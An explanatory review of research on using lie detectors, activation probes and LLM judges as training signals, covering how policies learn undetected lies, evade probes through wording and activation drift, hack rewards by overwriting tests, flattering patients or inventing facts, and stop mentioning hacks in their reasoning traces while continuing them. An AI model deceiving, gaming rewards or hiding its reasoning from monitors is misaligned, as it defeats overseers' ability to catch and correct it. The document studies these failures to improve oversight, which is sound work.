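Whether a policy learns this depends on how it is trained. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it writes during training. Cundy and Gleave used an on-policy method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average.

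In off-policy training, the model learns from existing answers rather than from answers it generates during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO), as Cundy and Gleave used it, trains the model on the labelled pairs from the dataset to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Policies trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time once the detector's true positive rate fell below about 70 to 75%, although lying without regard to the detector would have been worthwhile only below 33%. Nearly all their lies passed the detector used for the labels. DPO policies lied less than 25% of the time at realistic true positive rates, and they lied only gradually more as the detector got weaker. How often they lied roughly matched the share of pairs in which the labeller had picked the lie, which suggests that DPO learned how often the labeller preferred lies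 but not which lies it preferred.

Exploration explains much of the difference. If a detector catches 70% of lies and a model writes eight different lies in answer to one prompt, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%, assuming the detector catches each one independently. GRPO gives any lie that passes a higher reward than those that were caught. Across 150,000 training answers, the policy can learn what the passing lies have in common. But if the detector missed lies purely at random, as in Wong and colleagues' simulations, there would be no pattern to learn and no choice of words would help. DPO uses a single lie per prompt, so it has much less to compare.

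The GRPO policy learns about the detector only through the reward model, which must learn from the labels which lies go undetected. A stricter detector leaves fewer examples of these lies. Of the 58,500 pairs used for this stage, a detector that catches 70% of lies leaves about 17,500 undetected, and one that catches 95% leaves about 2,900. Cundy and Gleave also trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the labeller's choices. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, about 35% when the detector caught 88%, and almost none as the true positive rate approached 100%. Policies trained with this reward model kept lying at higher true positive rates than policies trained with the original one.

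So the honest policies may have been honest partly because the reward model had failed to learn the labeller's weakness. The labelling rule still gave the highest reward to an undetected lie. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation, because lying rose from about 25% with the 88% detector to about 90% with the 70% detector, while the reward model's accuracy changed much less.

### How the KL penalty keeps a policy honest

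GRPO also penalised KL divergence from a reference model. Cundy and Gleave had trained this model to imitate the preferred answers, and it did not lie at a substantial rate. A policy that maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence multiplies the reference model's odds of one answer over another by e^((difference in reward)/λ). An undetected lie earns 1 more point of reward than a truthful answer. If the reference model tells one undetected lie for every 20 truthful answers, the best policy at λ = 0.5 tells about 7.4 for every 20, so 27% of these answers are lies. At λ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and nearly every answer is a lie.

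The experiment followed the same pattern. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, policies trained with λ below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as λ rose. At λ = 0.001, the answers all followed one stilted template. With a detector that caught 90% of lies, λ mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to the reward model's training data, which contained too few undetected lies for it to learn to reward them, so the KL penalty had little deception to prevent. DPO policies trained with the 90% detector lied less than 10% of the time at every λ tested.

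This penalty kept these policies honest because the reference model was mostly honest, and it would preserve a dishonest reference model's behavior just as well.

### Below the threshold but far from typical

Cundy and Gleave examined a GRPO policy trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies. On 100 test prompts, the policy lied 93% of the time. Almost all its answers scored below the detector's threshold, but many scored far above truthful answers. Their scores resembled neither those of the truthful answers in the dataset nor those of the deceptive ones.

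Answers to a single prompt show how wide the gap can be. A virtual museum has an exhibit about a company's environmental achievements, which the assistant invented. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified them. The policy whose answers appear in the table was trained with a detector that caught about 68% of lies. The last column gives the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a lie to the probability of the truth.

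| Answer | Detector's probability of a lie | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer from the dataset | 0.000000018 | −17.8 |
| Policy: no audit yet, but the claims reflect the company's goals | 0.0000022 | −13.0 |
| Policy: the goals are part of a verified strategy, so no audit is needed | 0.00064 | −7.4 |
| Policy: the exhibit is based on verified data | 0.119 | −2.0 |
| Threshold used in training | above 0.999 | above 6.9 |
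| Deceptive answer from the dataset | 0.99999 | 11.7 |

The policy's plainest lie passed easily, yet its score was more than six million times that of the truthful answer. The labelling rule gave the policy no reason to lower the score further. A lie earns a reward of 2 whether it scores just under the threshold or the same as the truth, and moving further from the reference model increases the KL penalty. A penalty proportional to the score, such as the λs(x) term in the penalised objective, would reward any further reduction.

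This policy had learned to pass a cut-off without becoming typical, even in the detector's own feature space. By contrast, a GRPO policy trained with a 95% detector lied 8% of the time, and its scores closely matched those of honest answers.

### A second threshold or a second detector

A developer could catch many of these lies with a lower threshold that wasn't used for labelling. A threshold at log-odds of −10, for example, would flag two of the policy's three answers in the table and pass the truthful one. This would also cause more false alarms, sometimes a great many. Cundy and Gleave found that a DPO policy trained with an 82% detector also had raised scores, though 85% of its answers were truthful. Raised scores are a good reason to read a sample of the answers, but they don't prove that the policy is lying.

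For that purpose, the developer can compare whole sets of scores instead of judging answers one by one. Suppose 10% of trusted truthful answers score above some low threshold. Out of 100 similar answers from a new policy, about 10 should then score above it, give or take 3 or so. If 40 do, something has changed, even if all 40 score below the higher threshold used in training.

The lower threshold is useful as a check only if developers don't use it to label training data. Once they do, it is simply a stricter detector, and the lies that earn the most reward are those that pass it. Labeling with it may still be worthwhile, since policies trained with detectors above 90% were mostly honest, but the developers then need another check.

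*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports another case where a probe still ranked problems well after its threshold stopped working. The probe uses a model's activations to predict whether the answer to a problem can be derived. It was 99% accurate on one of the original models. In ten training runs where the model learned to bluff, the average score for problems without a derivable answer moved to the wrong side of the threshold, to between +2 and +13. But problems with a derivable answer averaged between +22 and +27, and the AUROC was still 92% to 99%. The probe mainly needed a new threshold, but a developer who kept the old one would have concluded that the probe was broken.

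Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate detector out of training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried this with toxic language in a small model, Gemma-3-1B. They had the model write five answers to each prompt, used a probe to pick the least and most toxic, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14%. After training, the probe used to pick the pairs still had an AUROC of 97.7%, and two probes not used in training averaged 93.8%. When a text classifier picked the pairs instead, the share of toxic answers fell to 11%, but the AUROC of the held-out probes was only 86.6%.

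This is encouraging, but Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once, measured toxicity on only 100 prompts and used the method that explores least. A held-out detector may also make the same errors as the first. In Borji's experiment with distorted photographs, the second detector failed too, even though the search had never used it.

### Larger models and a stricter judge

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, repeated the experiment on models from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers used a close relative of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to hold the divergence near 0.15 nats. Accurate detectors again led to mostly honest policies and weak ones to more lying, though the shift between the two was more gradual than in the 2025 experiment. The researchers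 attribute this difference mainly to how they controlled the divergence and to training the reward model for less time.

With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies was 34% in the smallest Llama model and 14% in the largest. The 34% probably includes many mistakes rather than lies, because small models often make up facts, and the smallest ones gave answers that counted as deceptive about 80% of the time before this training.

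Larger models produced policies that lied less overall, even though a better reward model can learn more precisely which lies the labeller likes. Hollinsworth and colleagues found this reward model effect when detectors caught 80% of lies or fewer. Across their runs, the policy lied more when the reward model more reliably scored undetected lies above honest answers. The reference model's own rate of undetected lies mattered about as much, and larger reference models lied less, which more than offset the effect of their better reward models. That balance could change with a reference model that is capable but less honest.

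Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that the 2025 figures probably understate the lying. In both studies a language model, GPT-4o, judged which answers were deceptive. They rewrote its instructions to cover lies of omission and tested both versions on a policy trained with a 70% detector. The measured deception rate was 57.5% with the old instructions and 74% with the new ones. A person reviewed the 33 answers on which the two versions disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which version, and agreed with the new one in 28 cases. The policy had learned to play down problems and change the subject, and these answers often got past GPT-4o with the old instructions as well as the detector used in training.

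### Lies the detector has not learned

These experiments are simpler than real training. They all train policies on DolusChat, where every comparison pairs a truthful answer with a lie, and labellers never have to weigh honesty against helpfulness. The lies contradict facts in the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could spot them without a probe. Cundy and Gleave ran GRPO only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

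In both studies, the original model processes the policy's answers and supplies the activations, so a policy can lower its score only by changing what it writes. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the same setup to keep the scoring stable during training. Probes that read the activations of the model being trained are more vulnerable, and Wong and colleagues found that simple ones were easy to evade. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked whether using the original model's activations had made their results look too good. They trained new probes on the finished policies' own activations and measured the same rates of undetected lying, but their policies had stayed close to the reference model. *Did you lie?* (2026), a separate evaluation of lie detectors, lists training models directly against detectors as an important next step.

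Detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a true positive rate of 90%, a detector trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a large Llama model, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%, so experts would receive about half of all honest answers. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat models that were simply asked to spot lies.

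Developers could avoid having experts check false alarms by giving every flagged answer a reward of −1, whether or not it is true. Cundy and Gleave estimated that this would save 48,600 expert checks in a typical run, but one of their policies lied much more when trained this way at a true positive rate of 95%. They suspected that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this problem, even when the detector flagged about half of all honest answers.

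Missed lies are a more serious problem, and a high true positive rate can hide them, because most of the lies used to train and test these detectors came from models that had been told to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues also collected a few hundred lies that their models told without being instructed to. The detector could hardly distinguish these from truthful answers to the same questions. At its usual threshold, it flagged 9% of these lies for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Under Cundy and Gleave's reward rule, such lies would receive average rewards of about 1.7 and 1.9, so a policy would get more reward for them than for the truth, even without searching for lies that evade the detector. Many of these lies are mild, and some reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does, but a policy rewarded for them could still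 learn to mislead people by leaving things out.

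## Probes and judges used as penalties in reinforcement learning

Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model and influenced the policy only through labels. In a large training run, it takes less compute to subtract the detector's score from the reward and to have a probe read the model being trained, which has already computed the activations. The policy can then lower the score in two ways, by writing something different or by representing the same text differently inside the network. Wong and colleagues studied this arrangement, along with judges and several variations on the penalty, in 670 training runs of Qwen3-4B.

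### Three tasks with a loophole

In the programming task, the model attempts medium and hard problems from the practice site LeetCode and solves about 20% of them before training. A program earns a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 more for passing the tests, but the model can overwrite the tests and get the full 3.5 for a program that doesn't work.

In the medical chat, a patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer earns 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it agrees with the patient's mistake, so the model can hack the reward by telling patients they are right.

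The third task is to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward combines detail, correctness and quality, with detail counting double. Accurate detail would have earned the highest reward, but the model learned to invent facts. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that a checker could confirm from Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%.

The model found the loopholes through GRPO, which compared 16 of its answers to each prompt. Nobody prompted it to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. Wong and colleagues repeated each setting with ten seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems. The model answered without writing out its reasoning, so the detectors could use only its finished answers.

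The probe for the programming task was trained on existing datasets of deceptive and sycophantic text, with no examples from the task. The judge, a much larger model (Qwen3 235B), received a description of how the answers would be evaluated and of reward hacking in general, but nothing about the loophole. Wong and colleagues set both detectors to flag about 5% of honest answers in validation data and subtracted 3.0 from the reward of every flagged answer.

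Most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained with the judge solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Models trained without the loophole did much better than either.

### What cheating was still worth

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. With the simulated detector that errs at random on 10% of answers, the penalty of 3.0 brings the average reward for cheating down to

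0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.

By the time cheating breaks out, the model solves about 35% of the problems it attempts honestly, so the average reward for an honest attempt is

0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

This calculation assumes that false alarms affect 10% of all honest attempts. If they occurred only on correct programs, an honest attempt would be worth about 1.44.

The table repeats the calculation for the other detectors, using the rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

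| Detector | Cheating flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Without a detector, cheating earns 1.95 more reward than honesty. For honesty to earn more, the penalty multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the detector flags cheating and honest behavior must exceed 1.95. With a penalty of 3.0, that difference must be more than 0.65. It was 0.64 for the judge and 0.41 for the probe, so the probe's penalty was too small to make honesty the better-rewarded choice even if the model had never learned anything about the probe.

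The 70% detector's results are harder to explain this way. By the same arithmetic, cheating should earn much more reward on average than not cheating under the 70% detector, and about the same under the judge. But the 70% detector did at least as well as the judge at suppressing reward hacking and preserving what the model learned about programming. The 70% detector mostly failed, so the judge should have matched it easily if the judge's error rates had stayed where they were before training.

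The 90% detector also has a weakness that averages over all problems don't show. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and on a problem that the model never solves, an honest attempt earns at most 0.5 while cheating still averages 0.8. An earlier version of the study, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), traced one run's collapse into reward hacking to this gap. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would lower the average for cheating to −0.1, but each false alarm would also take more reward away from an honest attempt.

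### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) independently compared random and patterned errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect answer checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then added errors to the checker. Accepting a wrong answer is like a detector missing cheating, and rejecting a right answer is like a detector raising a false alarm.

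Moderate random error in the checker slowed learning but barely changed the models' final performance. The effect was similar when the checker wrongly rejected answers with a particular feature, because the models learned to avoid that feature. When it wrongly rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled below its usual level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the model learned to write something resembling a program, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how good and how common the answers containing each word were initially. Rewarding a word that tends to appear in correct answers does limited harm, but rewarding a common and bad way of answering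 teaches the model to abandon good ones.

The number of errors the checker made was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the models. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low. When they changed it to accept errors in only one direction, it made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models did worse. The one-sided checker probably pushed them towards consistent overestimates or underestimates.

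In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and judges and similarly concluded that whether a policy can find an error and reproduce it matters more than how often the error occurs. Even a systematic error acts much like noise if the policy can't trigger it. In one study they cite, some programming tests accepted wrong programs, but rewarding those programs did not lower accuracy on new problems, and the errors did not spread over 800 training steps.

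Judge accuracy still matters. In another of the studies, judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Two ways past a probe

Wong and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evasion. In semantic evasion, the model writes answers that the probe would have wrongly scored low even before training. In representation evasion, the model's activations change so that the same answer scores lower than it did before training.

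To distinguish semantic evasion from representation drift, the researchers pass each answer through both the original model and the trained one, and apply the probe to both sets of activations. If the original model's activations give a low score, the evasion is semantic. Representation drift is the trained model's score minus the original model's. An answer that scores 0.9 on the original activations and 0.6 on the trained ones has a drift of −0.3. The average drift in the runs with an ordinary probe penalty was −0.24.

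In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came before activation drift. Cheating became the dominant behaviour while the activations had changed little. Anyone who examined only the final model would see that the probe no longer worked on the new activations, and might blame the drift for a failure that began before it.

The drift was concentrated near layer 22 of 36, the layer that the probe read. Wong and colleagues had also trained probes for other layers but did not use them in the penalty. Those probes showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9 and a slight change in the opposite direction at layers 27 and 35. The penalties were enough to change the representation, even though the training algorithm never differentiated through the probe.

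### Judges that took no part in training

Cheating answers that the judge missed were more likely than those it caught to include explanations or other text that made them look like ordinary work. Each of these features correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single one explains the evasion. Instructing the judge to disregard the model's explanations was not enough to prevent these mistakes.

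Training a policy against one judge can also reduce the accuracy of judges it never trained against. Wong and colleagues tested this on three of the runs. The accuracy of the judge used in training had fallen by 43 points, and that of three other judges, from different developers, fell by 34, 33 and 30 points on the same answers. The confidence intervals are wide, with the smallest plausible falls between 12 and 19 points, but the other judges had clearly lost much of their value as a check on the policy.

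Other studies also suggest that judges make many of the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. They also describe a policy trained against judges that reason before answering. It fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as ground truth, winning 89.6% of comparisons in one creative-writing test. A held-out judge is still a useful check, but its approval is weaker evidence than its accuracy before the policy's training would suggest.

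More capable judges remained more effective under training. Before training, GLM 5.1 was 85.2% accurate and Qwen3 235B was 85.7%, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer GLM. But after training, models penalised by GLM solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those penalised by Qwen. Having the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen more accurate at the end of training and GLM less accurate.

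### A probe trained on the cheating itself

The probe in these runs had not been trained on examples of the cheating it was supposed to catch, so Wong and colleagues trained another on answers from three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned to cheat. This probe had an AUROC of 98.3% and caught 92% of cheating answers in testing. They used it as a penalty when training with the same three seeds, and then with the other seven.

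None of the three reruns led to reward hacking, and the drift was zero. With the new seeds, the probe also suppressed cheating, but the drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as with the ordinary probe. This effect is surprisingly large, since a new seed mainly changes the order of the problems, and three runs are too few to explain it. In practice, few developers could afford to let a full training run go wrong, build a probe from the result and then repeat the run with the problems in the same order.

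*Steering RL Training* had reported more encouraging results. Its probe was also trained on examples of the cheating, and in three runs that used it as a penalty, the finished models never cheated in testing. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet one run in three failed with a simulated detector that was 90% accurate. A pattern in a detector's errors can therefore help prevent cheating. The researchers suggest that the probe may have been detecting precursors of cheating, in which case its false alarms would have discouraged the steps that lead to it.

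*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an intermediate version with two of the three tasks, still presented penalties as a viable approach. The later failures are largely consistent with these results, but they show how much the results depended on knowing the cheat in advance. An anomaly detector doesn't have that advantage, because it is meant to catch behavior nobody has listed.

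### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the threshold and the size of the penalty, which ranged from half the reward for a correct program to twice that reward. They also compared a fixed penalty for every flagged answer with one proportional to the detector's score, and with screening, which drops flagged answers from the update.

Weak penalties had no effect because cheating still earned a high reward after an occasional deduction, so the model had no incentive to evade them. As the average penalty grew relative to the rest of the reward, fewer runs ended in reward hacking (a correlation of −0.65) and the probe's scores drifted further downwards (−0.24).

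The strongest setting, a proportional penalty at double weight, caused a different failure. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped solving problems and gave worthless answers, such as trivial programs that didn't attempt the task. GRPO can favour such answers when the detector scores nearly everything as somewhat suspicious. Suppose the penalty is 6 times the detector's score, and an ordinary attempt scores 0.3 while a trivial program scores 0.03. A failed attempt then earns 0.5 − 1.8, or −1.3, while the trivial program earns about 0.3. The trivial program therefore earns the most reward on problems that the model can't solve. Drift in the collapsed runs with probes averaged −0.62, so the model's activations had also moved far in the direction that the penalty favoured.

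This collapse was rare overall, occurring in 12 of 670 runs. However, the usual anomaly penalty, λs(x), is also proportional to the score, and the least anomalous output may be one that does nothing.

In one run, a penalty damaged the detector even though the policy behaved well. The probe's threshold was so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start, and the model never took up cheating, so all the flags were false alarms. Over 400 steps the flags almost disappeared and the activations drifted by about −0.2. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on a fixed set of cheating answers, the share it caught had fallen from 89% to 48%, although the drop in false alarms had made it seem more accurate. Anomaly detectors, which also flag harmless novelty, could lose their sensitivity in the same way. The policy's outputs would not reveal the loss, which would matter only if the policy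 began to misbehave later.

### Screening instead of penalising

With screening, the runs that used probes showed no representation drift, probably because screening removes flagged answers before GRPO compares answers to the same problem. A penalty keeps them in the comparison with a lower reward, so training moves the model away from whatever distinguishes them from unflagged answers. Screening did not prevent semantic evasion, because cheating that the probe missed still earned its full reward. With judges, screening brought no benefit.

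Screening sometimes failed even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues removed every answer that both overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem, and 4 of 10 runs still ended in reward hacking. Some answers overwrote the tests but also contained a correct program. These didn't count as cheating, so they stayed in the data and earned full reward, and the habit of overwriting tests spread. A penalty would have punished the habit whenever the program was wrong, whereas screening only withheld the reward.

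In *Steering RL Training*, penalties suppressed cheating more reliably than screening out flagged answers. One screened run failed when the detector was flagging more than half of the answers. This left so few answers in each update that the cheating ones the detector had missed dominated what the model learned.

Occasionally using a reliable checker has similar limits. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker once every 10 steps was enough to rescue training that would otherwise have stalled. They had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

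### Easier problems and lower thresholds

Developers can also reduce the pressure to cheat by making honest work more rewarding. Wong and colleagues built an easier set of programming problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time. Without a detector, 60% of runs on this set ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the standard set. Across the monitored and unmonitored settings, cheating began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Training for twice as long barely changed the results, so the easier problems did not just delay the cheating.

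The way GRPO scales rewards makes this plausible. The algorithm divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. If one of 16 answers cheats successfully and the other 15 fail, the cheating answer's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If seven of the others are correct, it is only 1.0 above. The first successful cheats therefore change the model far more when it can't solve the problem honestly.

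For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues used easier problems and a lower threshold. They also added screening for probes and replaced the judge with a more capable one. In the medical chat task, the improved probe reduced sycophancy by 22.4 points compared with unmonitored training, and the improved judge reduced it by 23.2. Both brought it down to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole. Medical performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall measurably with the judge.

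The medical probe was a poor detector by the usual standards, with an AUROC of 65%. Lowering its threshold raised the share of sycophantic answers it caught from 18% to 75%, and its false alarm rate from 10% to 48%. This change helped remove the problem, but a developer comparing accuracies would have seen no improvement, because accuracy fell from 62% to 61%. Dropping so many honest answers was acceptable because screening doesn't train the model to avoid them.

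The two kinds of detector differed more on the biography task. The improved judge cut hallucination by 86.2 points and eliminated it by the study's definition, which requires both a high detail score and a very low correctness score. The checker could confirm 32% of claims, up from 23% before training but well below the 49% reached without the loophole. The improved probe cut hallucination by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of hallucinations in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged in training. Screening and easier problems made this probe's results slightly worse.

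An earlier conference abstract of the same work by Wong and colleagues reported that the improved designs reduced reward hacking from 70–100% of runs to none. The November 2026 version reports only that some of these designs reduced it to its level before training, and adds that no method fully removed it without some loss of performance.

### Evasion or a change of view

In the forum discussion of *Steering RL Training*, a researcher who had worked on a related study offered another possible explanation for the drift in the probe's scores. Training on successful cheating could change how the model represents cheating, so that it no longer registers as deceptive. Because the probe is meant to detect signs of deception, its score would then fall even without a penalty, and the model may not be learning to evade the probe at all.

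The researcher supported this with new measurements. When training used no probe, scores on a fixed set of cheating answers still fell by 0.17, about two thirds of the 0.25 drop with a probe penalty. The researcher also asked the models 20 questions about whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable. The original model endorsed it 6 times, the model trained without a probe 10 times, and the model trained with a probe penalty 14 times.

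In a further test without reinforcement learning, the researcher trained the original model to imitate cheating answers from the probe-penalised runs. Its probe scores fell by 0.27, as much as in the original runs. The probe had shaped the policy that produced those answers, and they disguised the cheating better than answers from other runs. But imitating disguised cheating that the researcher had obtained just by prompting the original model also lowered the scores, by 0.13.

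These results make it hard to attribute all of the drift to the penalty. But some of the drift in Wong and colleagues' runs can't have come from learning to cheat, because the activations also drifted in the run where the model never started cheating and on the new seeds where the specialised probe kept cheating low. The penalty is the likelier cause in those cases, though "evasion" is a poor term for it when there was little or no cheating to conceal.

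The screening results also give some evidence, though limited, that the penalty caused the drift. Models that learned to cheat under screening showed no drift, but the cheating answers that survived screening already had low scores, which left little room for them to fall.

Moving the probe to another layer would be a more direct test. If the penalty causes the drift, a penalty based on layer 27 should produce the largest drift around layer 27. If the model now considers cheating acceptable, the largest change should stay where the signs of deception were originally strongest, whichever layer the probe uses. Wong and colleagues used layer 22 because the probe worked best there, so both explanations predict the pattern they found. The forum researcher reported a large shift at layer 27 even without a probe, whereas Wong and colleagues found a slight change in the opposite direction there.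 A comparison on the same answers could settle that disagreement.

A second test would penalise the probe's score on a task with no loophole and measure the drift and the answers to the quiz. Drift with no change in the quiz answers would suggest that the penalty is the cause. Developers can prevent drift caused by the penalty by screening or by keeping the probe out of training. But if the cheating itself changes the model's representations, even a probe kept out of training will lose accuracy, and the only protection is to stop training from rewarding the cheating.

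## Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Wong and colleagues trained models that answered without writing out their reasoning first. Most leading models now reason in ordinary language before they answer, in text called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. A judge can read the trace as well as the answer, and developers can penalise the model for what the judge finds in the trace. The model may then stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving and only stop writing about it. In the second case, developers lose what is often their best evidence of the misbehaviour.

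### Why the trace gives hacking away

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Planning complicated cheating therefore tends to leave a written record.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces some of these records from OpenAI models in training. In one trace, the model writes, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." A judge that saw only the finished program would have to notice that the check was worthless and then rule out an honest mistake. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit rationale. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the trace can be far more effective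 than watching actions and outputs alone.

Anthropic was more guarded in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. The company has little confidence that any leading model's trace is a complete and accurate account of its reasoning, because researchers have often found models leaving out unflattering information. It makes the weaker claim that if Mythos Preview leaves a topic out of its trace, it is probably not doing long, step-by-step reasoning about that topic. In one test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and its performance did not suffer, so on those problems, at least, the model was not storing useful information in its exact wording.

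The reasoning trace is most dependable for catching misbehaviour that takes many steps to work out. It is less dependable for copying a leaked answer, which takes hardly any. In the essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research distinguishes a model's need to write down its reasoning from its tendency to do so, and expects training against the trace to weaken mostly the tendency.

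### Concealment on unfamiliar tasks

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI optimised a model heavily against a judge of its reasoning. The model kept hacking, but the traces disappeared from its reasoning. Both Wong and colleagues and Rogero cite this result as a warning. A 2026 experiment with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, suggests that models learn to leave more out of their reasoning than the hacks they have practised, so the damage may not be limited to those hacks.

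The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with leaked information that the model was instructed to ignore but rewarded for using. In the first set, the leak was a grader's incorrect scores. In the second, the user stated a belief, and the model was rewarded for agreeing with it. The third set leaked a few test cases that an incorrect function happened to pass. In the fourth, the rewarded option was morally corrupt but benefited the user.

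GRPO training rewarded the model for picking the favoured answer and keeping to a set format, and a judge penalised text that revealed the hack. The judge checked the trace in some runs and only the summary that the model writes for the user afterwards in others. It applied a stricter standard to the summaries, to imitate the closer scrutiny that final answers get in ordinary training.

The researchers trained each run on three of the four sets and held out the fourth, rotating which one they held out. They mixed in 800 ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, as a regulariser to discourage the model from changing more than it had to. A fifth set, in which the user holds a false and dangerous medical belief, never appeared in training. They trained with four seeds and measured how often the model hacked and how often a judge found signs of hacking in its trace.

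With the penalty on the trace, the models hacked the training tasks at close to the maximum rate, and the judge flagged almost none of their reasoning. This is unsurprising, because the penalty applied only to mentioning the hack, and the models were still rewarded for hacking. If a hack adds 1 to the reward and mentioning it subtracts 0.5, a model gets 0.5 for hacking openly, 1 for hacking silently and 0 for an honest answer.

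The results on the other tasks were less predictable, because training had given the models no incentive to hide their reasoning about those tasks. As training went on, hacking rose on both the held-out set and the medical questions, while reasoning about it disappeared and detection stayed near zero.

The same pattern appeared when training penalised only the summary. In one medical example, a model had to choose a treatment for a burn. In its trace, the model claimed to be confused about basic first aid, then chose the essential oils the user favoured. No grader had read any of the model's traces during its training.

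Pretended confusion was one of several disguises. Some traces consisted of barely relevant remarks, such as comments on the question's grammar. Others looked like normal work on the problem but arrived at the rewarded answer. An anomaly detector fitted to honest traces might well flag the irrelevant remarks, and also the pretended confusion, since first-aid questions rarely confuse a capable model. It would have much more trouble detecting the traces that looked like normal work, so a penalty based on its score would push the model towards writing those.

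The experiment shows that concealment can spread, but it gives little evidence of how often it does. The published curves come from the clearest of the four runs. Special tags marked the leaked information in training, so a model could have learned a rule about tags. When the researchers rewrote the held-out questions with the leak in plain prose, concealment still carried over, though less strongly. In Qwen3-8B it did so when the held-out set was the code or the leaked scores, but not when it was the user's beliefs. The tasks also required no reasoning to hack. Where a hack needs a written plan, a model that stops writing the plan may be unable to carry it out, and other researchers have found less concealment in such cases.

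### From the answer back to the reasoning

The summary results extend work that Drori and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Drori and colleagues showed that supervising only a model's outputs can make its reasoning less revealing on the tasks it trains on, and proposed two ways this happens.

One route is called parametric spillover. The same network writes both the reasoning trace and the answer, so training it to mention a leak less often in its answers may make it less likely to mention the leak in the trace too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this shared network among the reasons for growing concern about traces, and adds another cause, a badly specified reward.

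The other route, conditional spillover, works through the text. The answer follows the trace and depends on it. In a simplified form, GRPO changes the network in the direction

A × [∇log π(trace) + ∇log π(answer | trace)],

where A is the reward for the whole attempt minus the group's average, and each ∇ term is the change to the network that would most quickly make that piece of text more likely. A penalty on the answer lowers A, and A multiplies both terms.

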